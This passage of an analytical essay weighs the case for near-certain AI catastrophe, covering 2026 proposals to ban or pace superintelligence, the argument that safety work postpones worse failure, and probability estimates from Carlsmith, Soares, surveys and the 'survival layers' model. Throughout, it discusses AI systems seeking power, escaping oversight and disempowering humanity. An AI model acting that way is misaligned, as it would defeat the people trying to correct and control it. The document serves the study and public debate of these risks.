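The summary defined superintelligence to include systems that could match people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, which might include systems already on sale. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill on September 23, their press release, as reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The narrower wording leaves room for useful AI, but a regulator would have to determine whether a model could disempower humanity before there was any opportunity for that to happen.

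Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present course. The bill was nevertheless unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Even if it passed, it would at first stop only American developers. MIRI estimates that this would gain about six months unless other countries followed.

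Jacob Coxon also considered a halt, but it was not his main demand. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In a thread quoted in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian news report from Dalmacija Danas, he wrote that AI developers sincerely believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said Anthropic understood the stakes but was trapped in a race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly.

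Coxon was optimistic about coordination, and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He wrote that preventing a global race was harder and might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

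### Calls for a slower pace

Most of the year's other proposals concerned only the pace of development. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The 1,171 employees who signed it included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this made it easier to sign, because people could agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one.

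The signatories also disagreed about whether pacing would help. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

Amodei went further in September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he mentioned a global pause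 as a possibility but thought an agreement on one was unlikely.

Amodei was firmer in his November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason concerns trust, and the third concerns p, the probability of disaster. He rejects the idea that this probability is fixed and thinks good choices can make it very small. People who hold the shipwreck view think nobody yet knows which choices those are.

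Amodei proposed a law instead of a pause. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposal's five parts.

- Companies would assess the risks of a leading model before training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
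- Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a regulator required it, before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. They could still use it for safety work.
- Regulators could block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The last part of Amodei's plan could stop a particular project for a long time, but he did not say where the levels should be. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from speeding up dramatically, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for a much weaker bill. Both criticisms appear in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts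 and Lawmakers Warn*.

Other critics disliked the plan because it came from a leading AI company. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get rules that suited them. Researchers at the AI Futures Project used the same term but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, fearing that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's September essay, arguing that companies racing for market share should not police themselves, least of all the one in the lead. These critics give good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the law, but none shows that a slower pace would be a mistake.

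Governments have shown less interest in slowing down than the companies have. On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leading developers that committed them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but did not limit the pace of development. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said that day, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. China's *Global Times* described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

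There were also small signs of cooperation. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Neither would slow AI development, but both could help build the trust and verification that a halt would need.

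These events count against the strongest form of the social claim. Developers do respond to danger. An attack that injured nobody helped persuade the head of a leading company to call for a slowdown. But the responses so far have produced only weeks of delay, and the leaders of the two countries that matter most have not agreed to a halt.

Slowing AI development is also worth much less to someone who holds the shipwreck view. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent would halve the expected harm, but cutting it from 99 percent to 95 percent would still leave catastrophe very likely, so someone with that view has good reason to insist on a halt.

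### If a halt fails

In his "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky argued that someone who expects a halt to fail should keep improving the odds of survival. He called it ridiculous to think this meant accepting death, since acceptance would not improve those odds.

He also warned against making a plan seem hopeful by assuming that difficulties will disappear. For example, a plan might work only if alignment turns out to be easy, progress is slow and every company cooperates. If each condition has an independent 20 percent chance of holding, all three will hold less than 1 percent of the time. Work on the plan would not help in the other cases, some of which might have offered a better opportunity.

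Safety work can be worthwhile even when the odds are very low. If a research project raised humanity's chance of survival from 5 percent to 5.01 percent, it would save, on average, 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today. The same calculation applies to political work, and someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless may conclude that pursuing a small chance of a treaty would do more good. The calculation assumes, however, that safety work doesn't make matters worse.

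### Safety work as climbing chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, present an argument that AI safety work makes matters worse. In their analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will improve her grip and help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They argue that AI safety might likewise postpone failure until AI is powerful enough to do far more damage.

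The argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make the world worse.

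Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a puzzle and don't recommend that developers abandon safety. They consider three responses. Optimists can deny that failure is certain by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Others can try to limit the damage from failure, or argue that the effects of later events outweigh those of the first failure.

They find all three unpersuasive. Every safety measure relies on people who make mistakes, which limits how reliable it can be. Safety is also harder to achieve than damage because it requires precision, just as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the wall. Using powerful AI for protection may not help if protection and danger are evenly matched, because the danger will sometimes exceed the protection. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be the stronger of the two,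 but the later Luthor gets his first chance, the more damage he can do.

The argument depends heavily on how certain failure is. Suppose a failure now would cost 1 unit of harm and a later one would cost 10. If safety work has a chance s of preventing failure altogether and otherwise postpones it, the work reduces expected harm only if

10(1 − s) < 1

This requires s to be above 90 percent. If the later failure would be only twice as bad, 50 percent is enough. So the argument can hold even if the first premise is somewhat doubtful, as Cappelen and colleagues maintain, but only if the damage grows steeply. Damage to human life also has a maximum. If the first failure would kill everyone, postponing it gives people more years to live. Cappelen and colleagues concede that a maximum would limit the argument, but add that an AI could do worse things than kill people.

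The larger problem is with the second premise, because an early AI disaster is better than a late one only if it leads people to stop, or to build AI much more safely afterwards. A climber who breaks an ankle at four feet may still go back up and fall from the top. A worse failure later is no longer certain if people do stop or learn, but if they carry on whatever the danger, as the social claim holds, the early disaster only adds to the deaths. Someone who accepts the social claim therefore cannot easily use this argument against safety work.

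Cappelen and colleagues reply to the point about learning that their reasoning applies again to each new climb. But they treat every climb as equally dangerous. Aircraft became safer because investigators learned from crashes, and the July attack on Hugging Face gave researchers a lot to study without killing anyone.

The argument works best against safety measures that resemble a climber's chalk, which helps the climber get higher but provides nothing to grab in a fall. For example, training that makes a model just reliable enough to sell could bring in money for a more powerful model without making that one safe. Cappelen and colleagues accept that other measures resemble handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab. Monitoring that stops an AI agent after its first unauthorised action is closer to a handle. Halting development would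 keep the climber near the ground, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

### Fatalism

Fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will make a difference, requires much more than a high probability of catastrophe, because people could still affect when it happens or what happens before it. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. Even if nobody can save the town or the city, saving the 2,000 people in the village is worthwhile.

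They add that safety work could bring the end sooner by making AI attractive to investors. That would be a reason to choose one's work carefully, whereas fatalism would give no reason to prefer any choice. Fatalism can also help make its own prediction come true, because in the two-developer game, a developer who is sure that the rival will build has a reason to build, even if the rival would have been willing to pause.

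### Did the alarm start the race?

Critics of the movement say its warnings helped create the companies it now wants to stop. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could improve the behaviour of the rest, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing towards superintelligence also encourages the others to race.

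The charge gives some reason to think that warnings can backfire, but it has no bearing on whether they are true. People who hear that superintelligence would be powerful enough to defeat humanity may conclude that they should own it, especially if they doubt that they would lose control of it. Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous could prompt a similar reaction. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI so powerful that it made every other kind of national strength unimportant.

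### Violence

A more serious charge is that talk of near-certain extinction encourages violence. In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to pause development of the most powerful AI, condemned the attack.

Critics also point to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and has repeatedly said that individuals should not use violence. These are different, since all law relies on force as a last resort, but a desperate reader might miss the distinction. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may persuade himself that almost anything is justified. People who make such forecasts therefore have a particular duty to explain why violence is wrong.

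Violence would also fail by the movement's own reasoning. If several companies and countries are racing, killing one executive or burning down one office will not stop them. Attacks would frighten companies into greater secrecy and give governments a reason to treat campaigners as a threat. A treaty would require rivals to let inspectors into their data centres, and they are less likely to do that if they associate the cause with violence.

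## How the premises add up to near-certainty

Someone can find every premise of the shipwreck view convincing and still be far from certain of the conclusion. MIRI's version needs premises 2 to 5, and premise 6 turns it into a forecast. A person who is 90 percent sure of each of these five, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the probability of catastrophe at

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

Someone who is 95 percent confident in each of the five premises should be 77 percent confident of catastrophe, and 99 percent confidence in each gives 95 percent. A 99 percent forecast of catastrophe requires about 99.8 percent confidence in each premise. Yampolskiy's version relies on two claims, that nobody can control a superintelligence and that somebody will build one, so he needs to be only 99.5 percent sure of each to reach 99 percent. But he must also show that loss of control would be a catastrophe,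 and he concedes that it might not be.

These sums use the multiplication rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't require A and B to be independent. But the second number has to be the probability of B in a world where A has happened, and such a world can be hard to imagine. The answer also depends on whether people list the things that must go wrong or the things that must go right.

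### Carlsmith's 5 percent

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered catastrophes by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important work | 65% | 65% |
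| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for doubt at each step. Collections of specialised tools might do most of the work, so nobody would need systems that plan. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might remove most of it. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he expected smaller failures to make people more careful before losses reached that level. Even after a disaster on that scale, people might regain control.

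He called the result unstable. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. His estimate was also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. A company might, for instance, release a dangerous system by accident. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

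Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so the first two premises seem much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100 percent and leaving the other four unchanged gives a combined probability of 9.9 percent.

### Soares's 77 percent

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares replied that 5 percent was much too low. He used Carlsmith's shorter, three-step version of the argument: people become able to build such systems by 2070, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these steps 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent.

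Much of the gap comes from ordinary disagreement about AI and people. Carlsmith thought a trillion-dollar disaster might make the world take the danger seriously. Soares doubted that an AI able to do so much damage would stop short of killing everyone. He added that COVID-19 had been a warning about pandemics that cost ten trillion dollars, and predicted that governments would still not ban dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith answered that much smaller nuclear accidents had provoked strong reactions. But he was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because a world that had already suffered the disaster described in the fourth would probably be in deep trouble.

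Soares also objected to the method, arguing that people who divide a forecast into n steps and try to look reasonably uncertain about each tend to give each step about 50 percent. Whatever the subject, the answer then comes out near 1/2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination because Trump would have to survive six stages.

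Trump won, and the stages were less independent than they looked. Surviving the first two would be evidence that he was a very effective campaigner, and so more likely to survive the rest. Soares thinks forecasts about AI go wrong in the same way. If the first few premises come true, he argues, the people who predicted them were probably right about something more fundamental, so confidence in the later premises should rise sharply.

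Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require many things to happen. For example, the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should get a very low probability. Stating an argument in only one or two steps can hide how much it assumes. His three-step and six-step versions gave the same answer, but this is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he had tried to keep them consistent.

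Soares's best point is that the same modest-looking estimates can make catastrophe seem unlikely or near-certain, depending on which outcome is assumed to require several things to happen. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong and each has a 50 percent chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6 percent. If survival requires six things to go right and each has a 50 percent chance, the probability of catastrophe is 98.4 percent.

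As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. If they had a 20 percent chance even then, the total would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 38 percent

The three conditions might also be correlated, since a world with more time would probably develop a better research culture. Correlation makes it more likely that every condition on a list holds, which means catastrophe on Carlsmith's list and survival on Soares's.

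### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from the ways humanity could survive. It describes four, and any one of them would be enough.

1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, which they call a technical plateau.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
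4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

They compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only if the holes line up. They multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. The table shows several of their imaginary forecasters and the chance each one gives that a layer works if the earlier ones have failed. The last row adds someone who is 99 percent sure of doom.

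| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Near-certain of doom | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 99% |

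The pessimist thinks each layer fails nine times in ten and still gives humanity about one chance in three. To reach 99 percent, each layer must fail with a probability of

0.99^(1/4) ≈ 99.75 percent

The four layers don't have to be equally likely to fail, but the probability of catastrophe cannot exceed the probability that the most reliable layer fails. Someone who gives a lasting ban a 5 percent chance of success cannot put catastrophe above 95 percent, however likely the other three layers are to fail.

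"Doom" here means that, at some point in the next few thousand years, humanity goes extinct, its population falls drastically and lastingly, or AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. A ban would have to last that long to prevent doom, which is harder than pausing for a few decades. Cappelen and colleagues don't count a future in which AI rules but leaves people free in their private lives as doom. Holders of the shipwreck view would count it as a catastrophe, so given the same beliefs about AI, their probability of catastrophe should be somewhat higher than Cappelen and colleagues' probability of doom.

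A pessimist can also accept the four layers and divide each one into its requirements, as Soares did with survival. Suppose each layer works only if five things go right, and each of those has a 30 percent chance given that the earlier ones went right. Each layer then has a 0.24 percent chance of working, and with four such layers the chance of doom is 99 percent. If each layer has only two requirements, the chance of doom falls to 69 percent. Near-certainty can therefore come from fairly ordinary pessimism about each item on a long list, and whoever makes the list has to show that every item is necessary.

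### When the layers fail together

The layers might also share a weakness. A sudden jump in AI's abilities would rule out a technical plateau, leave no time for a ban, and come before alignment and oversight methods were ready. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of such a jump, and that each layer has a 99 percent chance of failing if it happens and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't.

On average, then, each layer fails 74.5 percent of the time. Someone who simply multiplied that figure four times would get a 31 percent chance of doom. The correct answer averages the two cases:

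½ × 0.99⁴ + ½ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 51 percent

The simple multiplication is wrong because each failure is evidence that the jump has happened. The first layer has a 74.5 percent chance of failing. If all the earlier layers have failed, the chance rises to 83 percent for the second, 89 percent for the third and 93 percent for the fourth. *AI Survival Stories* uses these rising figures, so its method is correct in principle. In practice, as Soares argued, people rarely raise their later estimates enough.

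Even with a common cause, 99 percent is hard to reach. If a sudden jump would make all four layers fail, and each layer otherwise had an independent 50 percent chance of failing, a forecaster would still have to be 98.9 percent sure of the jump. The estimate then depends almost entirely on that one claim, for which the evidence is mixed.

Carlsmith suggested that the most important common factor behind the premises might be whether Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. Someone could then estimate how likely MIRI's whole theory is to be true instead of judging each premise separately. This is a fair way to handle correlation, but it doesn't lead to near-certainty either. A person who thinks MIRI is 80 percent likely to be right, and would put the risk at 10 percent if it is wrong, should put the overall risk at no more than 82 percent.

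### What individuals estimate

A person's "P(doom)" is their stated probability of an AI catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare because they refer to different events, periods and conditions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the figures for Yampolskiy and for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic. Bensinger and colleagues give MIRI's figure. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke to the BBC in September 2026, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times.

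| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Field gives none | Field gives none |
| MIRI's research leadership | "Upward of 90%" | Human extinction | None | No aggressive policy response soon |
| Soares | 77% | Catastrophe by Carlsmith's three steps | By 2070 | None |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade of September 2026 | None |
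| Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade of September 2026 | None |
| Carlsmith, in 2022 | More than 10% | Permanent loss of human power to AI | By 2070 | None |
| LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe from AI | Field gives none | Field gives none |

MIRI's condition makes a large difference. Someone could accept its 90 percent, give a sufficient policy response a 30 percent chance, and assume that such a response would remove the danger. That person's overall estimate would be 63 percent.

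The period an estimate covers matters as much. A constant risk of 10 percent per decade would add up to 65 percent over a century. Hubinger made no claim about later decades, so his figure is not a lifetime total. He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic, and he later said the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

Details like these easily get lost. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which is a much stronger claim.

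Hinton's answers show how one person's estimate can change with the question. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. They also quote him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk of "the existential threat" was more than 50 percent, though he gave no period. In September 2026 he gave a 10 percent chance within 10 years, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

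LeCun and Yampolskiy, at opposite ends of the table, agree on more than one might expect from their numbers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast, including in interviews with both men. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

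LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of faults for a century or more. In the terms of *AI Survival Stories*, LeCun is relying mainly on oversight. To put the probability of catastrophe near zero on the strength of oversight alone, he would need to be almost as sure that it works as Yampolskiy is that it fails.

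### What surveys found

In the largest survey, conducted in 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Field, roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent.

The question's wording affected the answers. AI Impacts asked one group how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked another group the same question but specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and the median was 10 percent. A catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. The second median was probably higher because naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

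In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people argued about risks to humanity for several months to get past their first impressions. About half were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI specialists and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters, and the months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

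A survey from December 2024 found an even wider spread. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, half at 10 percent or less, and three quarters at 25 percent or less. The remaining quarter gave higher estimates, up to 100 percent. He concludes that an outsider cannot defer to the experts because they don't agree.

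To find out what lies behind such differences, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, and the 111 who replied fell into two clusters of belief. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

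The two clusters don't divide neatly into worried and unworried respondents. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two answers are compatible because someone can find a 99 percent estimate of catastrophe absurd and still be alarmed by a 5 percent chance.

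Field also found that 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. He takes this as a reason to explain the ideas better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the correlation doesn't show that the arguments would persuade everyone else. The sample was also small and included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge to which Field belonged.

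### Can anyone be that sure?

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no records of earlier superintelligences from which to estimate the risk of catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), so each estimate combines a person's own judgements about timelines, alignment and government. Shendruk complains that a percentage makes such a judgement sound scientific when no data support it.

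Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that any such figure is a degree of belief. People form similar estimates when they put the chance of a tedious meeting at 50 percent without counting past meetings. The theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, and a consistent person could say 1 percent or 99. P(doom) is therefore not a measurement of the world, though it can still be useful for planning. A critic can fairly ask what evidence the forecaster has for a figure so close to 0 or 100 percent.

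Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that policymakers use more than a single probability. His institute, CSET at Georgetown University, recommends a pair of numbers called belief and plausibility. Belief is the weight of evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is the weight of all evidence that doesn't contradict it. If 10 percent of the evidence points to a catastrophe, 30 percent points against it and the rest fits either outcome, then belief is 10 percent and plausibility is 70 percent.

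The wide gap reflects how little anyone knows, which a single figure such as 40 percent would not show. Near-certainty on this measure would require belief itself to be close to 99 percent, with hardly any neutral evidence. Yet holders of the shipwreck view often argue that good behaviour from today's models is neutral evidence.

Others point to the record of past predictions of catastrophe. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of this kind admit in Breakthrough Journal that they are not experts on AI, but their experience has taught them to distrust seemingly precise claims about catastrophe and to check each supposed route to it. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like one very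 specific way things could go. He thought visions of that kind were usually wrong.

The record of extinction predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Famines leave survivors, so correct predictions of famine can be recorded. The predicted famines that never happened are evidence that intelligent people can become much too confident about a disaster when they have a persuasive theory, but not that superintelligence is safe.

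Selection distorts the estimates too. Carlsmith noted that he and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Selection can also lower the estimates, since people who expect AI to kill everyone might avoid a career in building it. A low response rate makes both problems worse.

More outsiders are now looking at the question. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who used to worry more about climate change, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be.

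A reader of the exchange between Soares and Carlsmith accepted that MIRI's claims might be true but could not understand how anyone could be more than 95 percent sure of them. The claims concern systems that nobody yet knows how to build and depend on concepts that researchers still find confusing. The reader thought this ruled out confidence in either direction.

That last point is also the best reply to people who dismiss the risk, because low estimates have no better data behind them. The headline figure of 1.6 percent in Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* comes largely from a choice of method. Bates argues that averages mislead when someone's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 50 percent. The ordinary average is about 25 percent, but the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 2 percent.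 The ordinary average is the right one for deciding whether to build superintelligence, because there is an even chance that the person would be accepting a 50 percent risk.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that stories in which everything turns out well are speculative, which is the objection critics raise to stories of AI takeover. To keep the risk below 5 percent, someone who sees a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI will one day exist must be at least 75 percent sure that safe goals or oversight will work.

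But a low estimate can require much less confidence than an extreme one. In the four-layer model, the risk falls to 5 percent if each layer has just a 53 percent chance of working, but reaches 99 percent only if each has a 99.75 percent chance of failing. Going from 10 percent to 99 percent means multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 891, which would take about ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that survives. LeCun would need about as much evidence in the other direction to go from 10 percent to 0.01 percent.
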